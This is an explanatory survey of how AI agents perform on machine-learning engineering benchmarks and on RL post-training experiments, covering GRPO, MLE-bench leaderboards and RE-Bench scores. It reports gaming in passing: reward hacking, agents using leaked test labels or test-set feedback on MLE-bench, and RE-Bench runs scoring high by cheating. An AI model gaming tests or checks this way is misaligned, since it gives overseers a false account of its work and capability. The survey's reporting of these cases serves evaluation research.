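# AI Agents on Machine-Learning Engineering and Paper-Replication Benchmarks: Can They Run RL Post-Training Experiments?

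## The parts of an RL post-training experiment

Machine-learning engineering is the work of training models, which includes preparing data, writing and running the training code, measuring the result and trying again. Since 2024 researchers have built benchmarks that measure how well AI agents do this work. An agent here is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly running commands on a computer and reading their output. In MLE-bench, agents enter old data-science competitions. In RE-Bench, they take on open-ended research tasks that human experts have also attempted, and in PaperBench, they rebuild the experiments of published papers. PostTrainBench and Agent^2 RL-Bench, both from 2026, come closer to the daily work of an AI laboratory because the agent receives a raw language model and has to improve it by training.

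Much of that training now uses reinforcement learning (RL), so an obvious use for an agent is to run an RL experiment on its own. A benchmark score isn't enough to decide whether that is wise, because such an experiment has many parts and each benchmark covers only some of them. The benchmark's designers supply the other parts or leave them out.

### Base models, imitation and rewards

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It has learned a great deal but is bad at using that knowledge on request. Post-training is further training that makes it follow instructions, reason through problems or use tools.

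The simpler kind is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect questions with good answers, and training raises the probability that the model assigns to each token of those answers. Every token provides some training signal, so SFT takes little compute and usually runs without problems. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book about RL on one or a few graphics processors (GPUs), describes a run of 313 steps on a few hundred worked solutions. The share of next tokens that the model predicted correctly rose from 75.4% to 93.3%. This share measures only imitation, and a model that predicts the tokens of existing solutions very well can still write nonsense when it has to produce its own.

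In RL, the model writes an answer (a rollout), something scores it (the reward), and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score can come from a second model that mimics human preferences. For mathematics and code, it can come from a program that compares the final number with the known solution or runs tests. This is called RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and *Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization for Low-Rank Adaptation in RLVR* (2026) says it has proved effective in both fields. A program is less easily swayed by an answer's style than a preference model is, but it checks only what its author thought to check. An answer that passes the check without solving the problem earns the same reward as a real solution, so RL reinforces it too, which is known as reward hacking.

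SFT usually comes before RL, and *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this order as the common pipeline. SFT comes first because RL can only reinforce something the model already produces occasionally. When Verma trained a model to use a search engine, every query was malformed at first, so every rollout failed the format check and the reward stayed flat. A short round of SFT on a few hundred well-formed examples was enough to make some attempts pass, and RL then began to work with the same reward function.

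Memory is the other practical constraint. Updating all the weights of a model with 7 billion parameters can take more than 100GB of GPU memory, according to *Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization for Low-Rank Adaptation in RLVR*. The H100, a standard data-centre GPU, commonly has 80GB. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the memory needed by freezing the original weights and training two thin matrices whose product is added to each large one. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, a LoRA of rank 8 trains 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million, or 0.4% as many. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) cites evidence that LoRA performs about as well as full training in RL, even at minimal rank. It also mentions an RL run on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that cost roughly $9, so small RL experiments are cheap enough to give to an agent freely.

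### GRPO, with numbers

The most common RL method for this work is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Any such method needs to know whether a reward was good or bad for the problem at hand. Older methods train a second network, often as large as the first, to predict the reward that a prompt should bring. GRPO has the model answer the same prompt several times and compares the answers with one another. Each answer gets an advantage:

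advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a model writes four answers to one problem, and they receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean reward is 0.5, and every reward is 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation. A right answer gets (1 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = +1, and a wrong one gets (0 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = −1. Training then raises the probability of every token in the first and fourth answers and lowers it for the second and third. Clipping stops training from moving a token's probability further once it has changed by about 20% from its value when the model wrote the answer. Many runs also add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model.

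If only one of the four answers had been right, the mean would be 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the correct answer would get +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The one correct answer is reinforced more strongly, but the overall update is slightly smaller. Bay and Yearick (2026) proved why in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. With right-or-wrong rewards and k correct answers in a group of G, the standard deviation is √(k(G − k)) ÷ G, and the update equals the standard deviation times the contrast between the right and wrong answers. The standard deviation is largest when the group splits evenly.

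The advantage is zero when every answer in a group earns the same reward. If all four answers earn 0, the mean is also 0, so no reward differs from it. (The standard deviation is 0 as well, so working code adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.) The model learns nothing from that problem, and the same is true if all four answers are correct. Bay and Yearick call such groups silent. If the model solves a problem with probability p, a group of G answers is silent with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. With eight answers per problem, that is under 1% for a problem the model solves half the time, 66% for one it solves 5% of the time, and 100% for one it never solves. Bay and Yearick put the overall share of silent groups at 44% on a collection of 215,608 real mathematics problems with known solve rates, so even a healthy run can learn nothing from almost half its groups.

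Sampling more answers per question wastes fewer groups. DeepSeek sampled 64, and at that size a problem the model solves 5% of the time produces a group with no correct answers, and so no learning signal, only about 4% of the time. This takes eight times the generation work of a group of 8. *DAPO* (2025) instead keeps drawing prompts until every group in the batch contains both right and wrong answers. Neither method helps if the target model (the model in training) never solves any of the problems. It then needs easier problems, some SFT first, or a reward that gives partial credit. Verma ran into this problem in a first RL run, where the reward stayed at exactly 0.000 for 156 steps.

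### The agent and the model it trains

These benchmarks involve two language models. One drives the agent, and the other is the target model, which is usually far smaller. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) uses target models with at most about 4 billion parameters. It describes the agent as a model plus a scaffold, such as Claude Code or Codex CLI. The scaffold is software that repeatedly shows the model its context, runs the commands it issues and adds the results to the context. A benchmark score therefore reflects the combination of model and scaffold.

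The terms are easy to confuse because the target model may itself be learning to act as an agent. In single-turn RL, a rollout is one answer to one prompt. Wolfe's *Agentic RL* explains that in multi-turn RL, a rollout is a sequence of actions and replies from an environment, such as a file system or a website. The reward calculation barely changes, but the engineering gets much harder. Rollouts that edit files would interfere with one another in a shared environment, so each needs its own copy in an isolated container. Wolfe quotes a team whose training launched 512 of these containers in parallel at every iteration and eventually crashed the software that managed them. An agent's ability to run GRPO on arithmetic problems therefore doesn't show that it can run multi-turn RL.

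### The stages, and how each goes wrong

Surveys of automated research tend to divide the work into the stages of producing a paper. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), for example, classifies systems by stages that run from ideation and literature search through coding and analysis to writing and review. RL post-training needs a finer division of the middle stages, where most of the problems occur. Suppose someone wants to know whether partial credit works better than right-or-wrong rewards for a small base model learning school mathematics. Partial credit keeps the rewards within each group of sampled answers mixed for longer, but it also gives the model more ways to collect reward without solving anything.

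1. State the question and the controls. The two runs should share everything except the reward: base model, problems, number of steps, test. One control is easy to forget. Base models often fail tests because they put the answer in the wrong format, as Rank and colleagues point out, so a run that taught only formatting can look like a run that taught mathematics. The typical failure is to start without any comparison that could separate the two.

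2. Set up the software and hardware. RL normally needs two programs side by side, an inference engine that generates the rollouts and a trainer that updates the weights. The trainer has to send the new weights across after every update. If it doesn't, the engine keeps generating from an old version of the model and no error appears. Most set-up failures are cruder than that. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *MLE-bench*, saw agents run commands that overloaded the machine's disk or memory, which killed the process and ended the run early.

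3. Prepare the data and the reward. Someone has to pick problems that the model solves sometimes, keep the test questions out of the training set and write the checker. Contamination, meaning test material in the training data, is the best-known failure and can happen by accident: Rank and colleagues came across a public dataset whose "train" portion actually held the evaluation questions. A checker that cannot read a correct answer is just as fatal and less famous. Verma recommends sampling a few groups before any training, to confirm that their rewards differ.

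4. Train. Generating rollouts takes most of the time, because the model writes them one token at a time, and the typical failure is a plan that does not fit the budget. In a run that Rank and colleagues print, an agent with ten hours in all started SFT on 203,178 examples. The command timed out after nearly six hours, 38% of the way through. The agent then cut the data to 20,000 examples and finished.

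5. Watch the run and repair it. The difficulty is that different faults look alike. On a small arithmetic puzzle, Verma got a flat reward that had nothing to do with the puzzle's difficulty: a limit of 256 tokens was cutting off every rollout before it reached an answer. With a limit of 1,024 only about 3% were cut short, and the reward climbed to 2.96 out of roughly 3. The opposite mistake nearly happened on a model with 32 billion parameters, where 70% of steps showed zero reward and Verma had already written the order to kill the run. Those steps were silent groups on hard problems, and the model was learning steadily from the others. The useful thing to log is the share of silent groups, split into all-right and all-wrong. The loss is a poor guide, since a drift penalty can keep it moving after learning has stopped.

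6. Evaluate. The reward during training is no substitute for a separate test: one of Verma's runs gained reward for 1,302 steps while its accuracy fell. Small tests mislead too. A ranking based on 36 samples came out in a different order at 500.

7. Decide what to try next. Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, distinguish execution from strategy. Changing the learning rate or fixing a bug is execution. Strategy is the choice of training method, data source and stages, so adding a round of SFT before the RL would be a change of strategy. The typical failure is to go on polishing the first plan after the results have turned against it, and they found that agents do this almost without exception.

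8. Report. A reader needs to know how many runs there were, which ones died, and how far repeated runs differed. The temptation is to present the best run as the normal one. Human researchers give in to it as well; Verma complains that the papers on these very algorithms have the failures edited out.

An error at an early stage often shows up only several stages later, in a form that hides its cause. For example, a bad checker shows up as a flat reward, and a leaked test question shows up as an excellent result.

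### Two meanings of "end to end"

When Lim and colleagues write that agents can post-train a model end to end, they mean that the agent prepares data, trains and evaluates the model, and submits a checkpoint (a saved set of weights) that scores higher than the base model. Rank and colleagues use the phrase the same way. This is an accomplishment, and it may be all that matters to someone who just wants a better model.

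Someone who wants to learn something from the experiment needs a finding that other people can rely on, and the score alone can't establish whether the agent produced one. In the partial-credit experiment, two models with the same score would be a good result. A much higher score for partial credit would not show that partial credit helped if the agent had trained that model for twice as long.

DeepSeek's work on GRPO shows the difference between the two meanings. After RL, its 7-billion-parameter model scored 88.2% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and 51.7% on the harder MATH, and it beat the pre-RL version on every benchmark in the comparison. By the first meaning, the job was done. These scores couldn't explain why RL had helped, so the team drew many answers per question and measured how often the majority answer was right and how often at least one answer was right. *DeepSeekMath*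 reports that RL raised the first rate and left the second unchanged. The paper concludes that RL apparently made the model more reliable at problems it could already sometimes solve, without adding to its fundamental abilities.

Benchmarks mostly grade scores, presumably because a score is much easier to grade than a finding. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) makes the related criticism that current evaluations of AI research ability, including MLE-bench, RE-Bench and PaperBench, mostly cover tasks related to software engineering.

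The table below shows how the five benchmarks treat each of the eight stages. "Graded" means that a grader examines the stage itself. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) has the most graded stages because it reruns the agent's code on a fresh machine and marks separately whether the code is right, whether it ran and whether the results match. PostTrainBench grades one stage, using a judge model to look for test questions in the training data. "Recorded" means that a person can see what the agent did at a stage, but no mark depends on it. *Agent^2 RL-Bench* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this by logging every submission and code revision. "Score" means that the stage shows up only through its effect on the final number, and "no" means that the designers supply the stage or do not ask for it. RE-Bench's row is the roughest because its tasks differ a good deal from one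 another. The first and last columns, which matter most for a trustworthy finding, are empty for all five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Question and controls | Set-up | Data and reward | Training | Watching and repair | Evaluation | Next step | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench | no | score | score (data only) | score | score | score | score | no |
| RE-Bench | no | score | varies by task | score | score | score | score | no |
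| PaperBench | no | graded | graded | graded | score | graded | no | no |
| PostTrainBench | no | score | graded (contamination only) | score | score | score | score | no |
| Agent^2 RL-Bench | no | score | recorded | recorded | recorded | recorded | recorded | no |

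## Training models to a fixed metric: MLE-bench

MLE-bench covers the middle stages on that list. Its tasks come from Kaggle, a website where organisations post a dataset and a metric and people compete to build the model that predicts best. To build the benchmark, Chan and colleagues at OpenAI started from 5,673 finished competitions, dropped the informally run ones, screened the remaining 586 by hand and kept 75. One task is to detect whale calls in audio recordings, and another is to predict the price of a taxi ride.

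The agent gets the competition's description, labelled training data and unlabelled test data. It has 24 hours on a machine with one A10, a data-centre GPU with 24GB of memory, and must produce a file of predictions for the test data. Kaggle often keeps its test labels private, so Chan and colleagues usually made a new test set from part of the public training data. A tool checks the file's format but gives no score, so the agent has to hold back some labelled data (a validation set) to see whether it is improving. It may not write predictions from its own knowledge or look up other people's solutions.

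The designers also estimated how long an experienced engineer would need to produce a sensible solution, excluding training time. They rated 22 tasks Low (under two hours), 38 Medium (two to ten hours) and 15 High (more than ten hours). One pass through all 75 tasks takes 1,800 GPU-hours, so many teams run only the Low tasks, known as MLE-bench Lite.

### How an agent wins a medal

The grader places the agent's score on the leaderboard of the people who entered the original competition. The medal thresholds follow Kaggle's own rule:

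| Teams in the competition | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | top 40% | top 20% | top 10% |
| 100–249 | top 40% | top 20% | top 10 teams |
| 250–999 | top 100 teams | top 50 teams | top 10 teams, plus 0.2% of the field |
| 1,000 or more | top 10% | top 5% | top 10 teams, plus 0.2% of the field |

The taxi competition had 1,485 teams. Bronze required a place in the top 10%, which meant 148th or better, and silver required 74th or better. The gold cutoff was 12th, which is the first ten places plus 0.2% of the number of teams (2.97, rounded down to 2). An agent that placed 150th would have beaten about 90% of the teams but earned no medal, while 36th place would have earned bronze in a competition with 90 teams.

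The main score is the share of attempts that win any medal. This is a demanding measure (only nine people have ever won medals in 75 different Kaggle competitions), but it is also unstable. *MLE-World* (2026) describes a competition on spotting cacti in aerial photographs where 150 teams share a perfect score of 1.0, so an agent that scores 0.99996 wins no medal. In the same experiments, no agent won a medal on nine of the tasks, and 17 of the 31 golds came from a single task. One agent won gold at twice the rate of another, even though it submitted fewer valid files and ranked ten percentile points lower on average. A difference of a few points in medal rate is therefore not enough to choose one agent over another.

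### From 17% to about 70%

In October 2024, the best combination of model and scaffold was OpenAI's o1-preview with AIDE, a scaffold built for Kaggle competitions. It won medals in 16.9% of its attempts and failed to produce a valid submission in 17%. The choice of scaffold already made a large difference. GPT-4o won medals in 8.7% of attempts with AIDE, but in 4.4% with OpenHands and 0.8% with MLAB, which are both general-purpose scaffolds. Those two tended to end their runs early, sometimes within minutes, even though the prompt told the agent to use the whole day, whereas AIDE kept prompting the model to improve its solution.

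The best score on the official leaderboard passed 31% in May 2025 and 56% that December. On 3 February 2026 an agent called Disarray, which combines four models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, reached 77.78%.

That entry is marked in the column for known leakage. According to the column's footnote, agents can partly exploit some of the tasks, and for submissions after 24 April 2025 the mark means that the team itself reported using leaked test labels. Two entries, Disarray and LoongFlow, have the mark. The maintainers later moved both to a separate table because the entries had used feedback from the test set.

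Test feedback helps because an agent produces many candidate solutions but has to submit one. An agent that follows the rules chooses by validation score and sometimes chooses wrongly, which an agent that can see test scores avoids. When Chan and colleagues gave GPT-4o 100 hours per task, its medal count sometimes dropped because the AIDE scaffold had replaced a better solution with a worse one.

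The mark relies on teams reporting themselves, so an entry without it isn't necessarily clean. Leeroo, which is on the main table at 50.7%, stopped searching as soon as the official grader reported a medal. Critics have also pointed to published code for Famou-Agent 2.0 (64.4%) that scores candidates on the test set, although its team said feedback came only from validation data.

Two later systems kept test labels away from the agent. *ScienceFlow* (Huawei, 2026) reports 70.2% in August. *Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports 70.7% in November, and 76.0% when the agent had 48 hours. Each Pro² figure comes from a single run. Its 24-hour run won 53 medals, and ScienceFlow's three runs won 54, 53 and 51, so the two systems do not really differ at the standard 24-hour limit.

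| Date | Agent | Low | Medium | High | All | Reported use of test feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2024 | AIDE with o1-preview | 35.9 | 8.5 | 11.7 | 17.1 | no |
| Jun 2025 | ML-Master | 48.5 | 20.2 | 24.4 | 29.3 | no |
| Sep 2025 | R&D-Agent with GPT-5 | 68.2 | 21.1 | 22.2 | 35.1 | no |
| Dec 2025 | ML-Master 2.0 | 75.8 | 50.9 | 42.2 | 56.4 | no |
| Feb 2026 | Disarray | 90.9 | 72.8 | 71.1 | 77.8 | yes |
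| Feb 2026 | LoongFlow | 77.3 | 63.2 | 40.0 | 62.7 | yes |
| Aug 2026 | ScienceFlow | 80.3 | 74.6 | 44.4 | 70.2 | no |
| Nov 2026 | Pro² Agent, 24 hours | – | – | – | 70.7 | no |
| Nov 2026 | Pro² Agent, 48 hours | – | – | – | 76.0 | no |

(All figures are percentages of attempts that won a medal. The leaderboard's 17.1% for AIDE differs slightly from the 16.9% in the original paper.)

Disarray leads ScienceFlow by nearly six medals, four of them from the 15 High tasks. ScienceFlow is slightly ahead on the Medium tasks. A medal rate of about 45% on the High tasks is therefore a better guide to what agents can do without test feedback than Disarray's 71%.

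The Low tasks no longer separate good agents. Several systems have scored exactly 80.3%, and Orze's developers report that their open-source agent won medals in 20 of the 22 tasks, with submissions chosen only by cross-validation. A handful of Low competitions remain difficult, including the taxi competition, where none of ScienceFlow's three runs won a medal.

Hardware also varies between entries. One team's agent, MARS, scored 56.0% on a single A100 GPU, and its successor, MARS+, scored 62.7% on two faster H100s. *Praxist* (2026) keeps its results separate from the leaderboard because of such differences in how teams run the test.

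### Where the gains came from

Much of the early work was on search. AIDE organizes the model's scripts in a tree. It drafts several solutions, runs them, repairs the broken ones and tries to improve the promising ones. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) splits this procedure into two parts that can be varied separately. The search policy picks which earlier solution to work on next, and the operators are the kinds of change the model can make to it. A greedy policy always returns to the best solution so far. Monte Carlo tree search also spends some attempts on branches it has barely tried, and an evolutionary policy keeps a population of solutions and derives new ones from it. The best pairing of policy and operators raised the medal rate on MLE-bench Lite from 39.6% to 47.7%. Toledo and colleagues stress that the pairing mattered, so a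 better policy may not help if the operators are poor.

Elaborate search doesn't always do much better than simple search. *FML-bench* (2026) compared six agents on 18 research tasks, and a simple greedy agent nearly matched the best tree-search agent. Greedy search did well on tasks where many different changes would help, while broader search did well on tasks where few would.

Letting the agent fully restore an earlier state does seem to help. ScienceFlow saves the whole workspace at each result, including trained weights and intermediate files. In a competition on telling icebergs from ships in radar images, the agent stopped making progress with one kind of neural network. It restored an earlier state and trained a different kind of model on features the old networks had already computed. Over the run, the validation loss fell from 0.110 to 0.060. When the team removed the step where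 the agent decides whether to continue or go back, the medal rate on Lite fell from 80.3% to 66.7%.

Stronger models account for another part of the rise, and running an old scaffold with newer models gives an estimate of how much. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) reports that its own agent won 16 medals on the 22 Lite tasks, 23.1% more than AIDE in the same test. AIDE therefore won 13 of 22, or 59%, compared with 36% with o1-preview in 2024. The two set-ups differ, but most of that increase presumably came from newer models. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) provides similar evidence, since the M2.7 model averaged 66.6% on Lite with little more than a memory file and a step for criticising its last attempt.

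Results are different on the hard tasks in the High split, where *MARS* (2026) ran AIDE with Gemini 3 Pro and got 17.8%, only six points above o1-preview's result. The MARS agent, using the same Gemini model, has 37.8% on the leaderboard. AIDE produced a valid file in only 55.6% of its attempts, so much of the gap comes from failure to finish. A purpose-built scaffold helps a small model even on easy tasks. In *MLExpert* (2026), the same small model won medals in 47.0% of Lite attempts with such a scaffold and 36.4% with Claude Code.

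The gains that are hardest to interpret come from prior knowledge. *Toward Ultra-Long-Horizon Agentic Science* (2026), the paper on ML-Master 2.0, describes warming the agent up on 407 other Kaggle competitions. The agent in *Why Solve It Twice?* (2026) won medals in 40.9% of Lite tasks from a cold start and in 77.3% after several phases of accumulating skills. Pro² Agent begins by inspecting the data, listing what is likely to limit performance and searching the literature for remedies. Its first complete solution, before any revision guided by scores, won a medal in 57.6% of Lite attempts, compared with 12.1% for the first solution from a plain coding loop using the same models. Drawing on prior knowledge is good engineering practice, and a person would do the same, but it works here partly because thousands of people have already solved Kaggle problems and written up their methods.

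More time helps agents much more on some tasks than on others. *AIRA_2* (2026) followed one agent for 72 hours. On a task that required reading chemical structures from images, the agent rose from the 20th percentile at three hours to the 58th at 24 hours and the 69th at 72 hours. On a task that required recommending clothes to H&M customers, it rose only from the 27.6th percentile to the 29.6th over the same period.

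### Medical images as a counterexample

Kenia, Zhang and Rajpurkar (2026) applied the MLE-bench format to medical imaging in *ReX-MLE*. Its 20 tasks come from competitions and include outlining stroke damage in brain scans and finding diseased teeth in X-rays. They ran AIDE, ML-Master and R&D-Agent with GPT-5 for 24 hours per task on H100 GPUs. Most submissions ranked in the 0th percentile, and the three agents averaged 9.05%, 4.53% and 12.15%, respectively.

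These percentiles are much harsher than MLE-bench's because Kenia and colleagues compared each agent with at most the top ten human competitors. The 0th percentile therefore means worse than about the tenth-best entry, not worse than everyone who took part. But the raw scores are also poor. On stroke damage, the agents' Dice score, which measures the overlap between predicted and true regions from 0 to 1, was at most 0.04, while the human reference score was 0.79.

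Missing knowledge doesn't seem to explain this. Kenia and colleagues gave agents the winners' written reports for MLE-bench's medical tasks, but the results stayed well short of expert level. In one segmentation task, AIDE's score fell from 0.366 to zero. The agents had descriptions of the winning methods but couldn't get the three-dimensional data and specialised file formats to work. They also typically used only 10–20% of the GPU's memory.

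In a longer run of 72 hours on four of the tasks, R&D-Agent scored 33%, up from 25% on the same four after one day. AIDE's average on them fell from about 17% to 6%. R&D-Agent's 12% is an average over all 20 tasks, so it is not comparable with the 33%.

The paper's claim that the choice of model is secondary is less convincing. On the stroke task, replacing GPT-5 with Claude raised ML-Master's Dice score from 0.00 to 0.65. The swap turned a broken pipeline into a working one, although the new score is still at the 25th percentile when compared with the ten best teams.

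These agents date from 2024 and 2025. ScienceFlow's later results on MLE-bench's medical tasks are mixed. It won medals for melanoma and lung fibrosis, where the older agents had fallen short. For breast cancer detection it scored 0.12, the same as the best older agent, against a human reference of 0.49. On a kidney-tissue task it scored 0.97, above the human reference and far above the older agents' best of 0.13, and it took under half an hour on average to reach its first medal. The kidney-tissue result is hard to trust. The test set has three images, and the maintainers list the task as faulty because files supplied with those images give away nearly the whole answer. The score doesn't show whether the agent read those files.

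### What carries over to RL post-training

Data handling largely carries over to RL post-training. The taxi competition has 55 million training rows, and the full benchmark takes up 3.3 terabytes. An agent that copes with this can probably filter a few thousand mathematics problems and format them correctly. Basic debugging should carry over too. Pro² Agent produced a valid submission for all 75 tasks, and no agent came close to that in 2024. ReX-MLE is a reason for caution, because the same debugging skill broke down when the file formats and libraries were unfamiliar, and RL software is much less familiar than a Kaggle script.

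Agents have also become better at using their time, but much of the improvement comes from the scaffold. ScienceFlow has a controller that monitors running jobs and stops those unlikely to produce anything useful. Without it, the medal rate on MLE-bench Lite fell from 80.3% to 69.7%, and the median time to a first medal in a competition on diabetic eye disease rose from 5.2 to 8.1 hours. A general coding agent given an RL run would not have this controller. Even with the controller, ScienceFlow's GPUs averaged only 27.5% utilisation.

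The search strategy transfers badly to RL experiments because it depends on quick feedback. Chen and colleagues count more than 70 solution variants in a typical 24-hour MARS run, or about one every 20 minutes. If a single RL run takes three hours, only eight fit in the same time. Eight noisy results are too few for trial and error to find much, so the agent has to choose its experiments carefully before running them. Pro² Agent's results are more encouraging, since it won medals in 66.7% of Lite attempts within its first five evaluated solutions.

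Kaggle also supplies the metric. In the partial-credit experiment from the previous section, the agent would have to write the reward and then check that a higher reward meant better mathematics. No MLE-bench task requires this. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that in real AI research, working out the dataset and the metric is often part of the problem. Because the grader scores only a file of predictions, an agent can also earn a gold medal without knowing why its model works.

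Pro² Agent does have one feature that comes close to an experimental control. Before each exploratory run, a second agent reviews the new code and sends it back if it changes more than one thing, apart from adjustments that the change requires. However, people wrote that rule into the scaffold, and following it earns no credit on MLE-bench.

Pro² Agent provides the most direct test of the inference because Chen and colleagues also ran it on PostTrainBench. The agent beat the median human in 84% of Kaggle competitions, but it averaged 30.7 on PostTrainBench, compared with 51.1 for the instruction-tuned models released by the target models' developers. Six general coding agents using other models scored higher than Pro² Agent, and the best scored 41.8. Those agents had ten hours on an H100, while Pro² Agent had 24 hours on an A100.

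## Improving training code against human experts: RE-Bench

MLE-bench ranks an agent against people who entered a competition with their own computers and deadlines. RE-Bench makes a more controlled comparison, because human experts and agents start from the same code and try to improve the same score, and the time they spend counts as part of the result. Wijk and colleagues introduced the benchmark in 2024 at METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do on their own.

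Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes RE-Bench as seven machine-learning research tasks that each take a person several hours of engineering. RE-Bench calls these tasks environments. Five of the seven are described here, without the scoring rule or separate results for the GPT-2 task.

- *Optimize LLM Foundry* supplies a script that fine-tunes a language model, and the agent has to make it run faster.
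- *Scaling Law Experiment* concerns the formulas that predict how a model's performance changes with its size and training. The agent never sees its score, so it has to judge for itself whether its answer is good.
- *Scaffolding for Rust Codecontest* asks for the software around a language model, so that the model can solve programming-contest problems in the language Rust.
- A kernel task asks for faster low-level GPU code. The Cognitive Revolution's *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, an interview with METR's Neev Parikh, mentions this kind of work at one end of the suite's range and the fine-tuning of language models at the other.
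- *Finetune GPT-2 for QA* asks the agent to turn GPT-2 into a question-answering model with RL.

The GPT-2 task is the closest to RL post-training. GPT-2, a base model that OpenAI released in 2019 with up to 1.5 billion parameters, tends to continue a question with similar text instead of answering it, so silent groups would be common at first. If it gives an acceptable answer 2% of the time, 85% of groups of eight answers are silent. A round of SFT that raises the rate to 30% cuts this to about 6%. The reward is also harder to write than in mathematics, because a program can't check an open-ended answer by comparing two numbers.

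### How the score works

The environments measure different things, so RE-Bench converts each raw result to a common scale. The starting solution scores 0 and a reference solution, written by a human expert, scores 1:

normalised score = (result − starting result) ÷ (reference result − starting result)

An agent whose result is halfway between the starting code and the reference scores 0.5. One that makes the code worse can score below 0, and one that beats the reference scores above 1.

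Scores above 1 are hard to interpret because they depend on the scale used to measure the raw result. In Google's published results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the agent cut the fine-tuning script's runtime from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the reference solution. If the formula uses seconds, the agent's score is 253 ÷ 206 = 1.23. If it uses the logarithm of the runtime, the score is 1.60. Google describes the result as double the human baseline, which matches the ratio of 94 to 47. An average over several environments therefore depends partly on such choices.

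The score also depends on how the time budget is divided. An agent with eight hours can make one eight-hour attempt, four two-hour attempts, or sixteen thirty-minute attempts. Only the best attempt counts, which is called best-of-k scoring, where k is the number of attempts. If four two-hour attempts score 0, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.2, the result for the eight-hour budget is 0.6, although the average is 0.225.

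Many short attempts help when a good solution is unlikely but quick to find. If a thirty-minute attempt has a 10% chance of finding one, sixteen attempts have an 81% chance of finding at least one. Short attempts don't help with a solution that takes three hours to build, because each attempt starts from scratch.

Google, for example, allows 32 hours per environment and divides them into 16 two-hour attempts. To estimate how much luck affects the result, it makes 24 runs, repeatedly draws samples of 16 from them and takes the highest score in each sample. If just one of the 24 runs went very well, it would appear in about half of the samples. For Scaling Law Experiment, Google averages the scores instead, because the agent doesn't see them and so can't pick its best attempt.

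### Human experts and the first agents

Wijk and colleagues collected 71 attempts by 61 human experts. The experts scored above zero, meaning they made some improvement, in 82% of the attempts. They matched or beat the reference solution in 24%, so the reference is a high bar for an individual expert.

| Time budget | First agents compared with human experts |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | about four times the human score |
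| 8 hours | narrowly below the human score |
| 32 hours | about half the human score |

The curves probably cross because people and agents use time differently. A person has to read the code and find out what makes it slow or inaccurate before changing anything, and two hours may not leave much time for the changes. An agent reads the code in seconds and can try an obvious improvement within minutes. After the first two hours, the person's time becomes more productive, because what they learn in the third hour guides their work in the fifth. The agent's extra time went mostly to fresh attempts, which can only bring the result closer to the best that a single attempt can achieve.

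The fourfold lead at two hours is also less impressive than it sounds, because human experts' scores were still very low at that point. Pass rates from METR's run logs, collected on Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page, make this clearer. A run passes only if its score reaches the threshold for its environment. OpenAI's o1-preview, a 2024 model, passed in about 1% of its runs, and the newer of two Claude 3.5 Sonnet versions passed in 9%.

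### Later scores

The same logs show how far the models have come.

| Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| o1-preview | 1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | 9% |
| o3 | 19% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% |

Claude Opus 4.6's exact rate, 0.9744, matches 38 successes in 39 runs. With so few failures, the suite is saturated for that model at this pass mark and can't show whether the next model is better. The table doesn't include later models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

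Scores did not rise steadily with newer models. GPT-5.3-Codex did worse than its predecessor, GPT-5, and both were far behind Claude Opus 4.6. RE-Bench has only seven environments, so a model that handles one badly loses up to a seventh of its score, and some runs have reached high scores by cheating. The gap between 25% and 97% is too large to be bad luck alone, but it doesn't show that one model is four times better at research engineering.

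Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) reports an average normalised score of 1.27 for that model, compared with 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. The newer score comes from Deep Think, a mode that spends more computation on reasoning, so the increase may not be due entirely to a better underlying model. Gemini 3 Pro roughly doubled the Gemini 2.5 models' scores on Scaling Law Experiment and Optimize LLM Foundry, but did about as well as they had on the other tasks.

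Gemini 3 Pro averaged above the reference solution in one set of results and had a 35% success rate in the other. Best-of-k scoring could explain much of the difference. If every attempt had a 35% chance of success, at least one of 16 would succeed 99.9% of the time, though the real chance varies by environment and the two organisations didn't use identical set-ups. The 35% rate is more relevant to someone who plans to run an agent once, and the above-reference average to someone who can run 16 attempts and reliably tell which is best.

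An average of 1.27 means that the best of 16 attempts typically beats one reference solution, not that the agent beats human experts who have 32 hours. Google also omits the GPT-2 and Rust tasks from its average because they need internet access, so the average doesn't include the one environment about RL fine-tuning.

### Why Google still sees no alarm

Google runs RE-Bench for early warning that a model is nearing one of the capability levels at which, under its safety framework, the model would need stronger safeguards. One of these levels is the ability to fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly the same cost. Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed below the alert threshold for this level even though its average RE-Bench score beat the reference.

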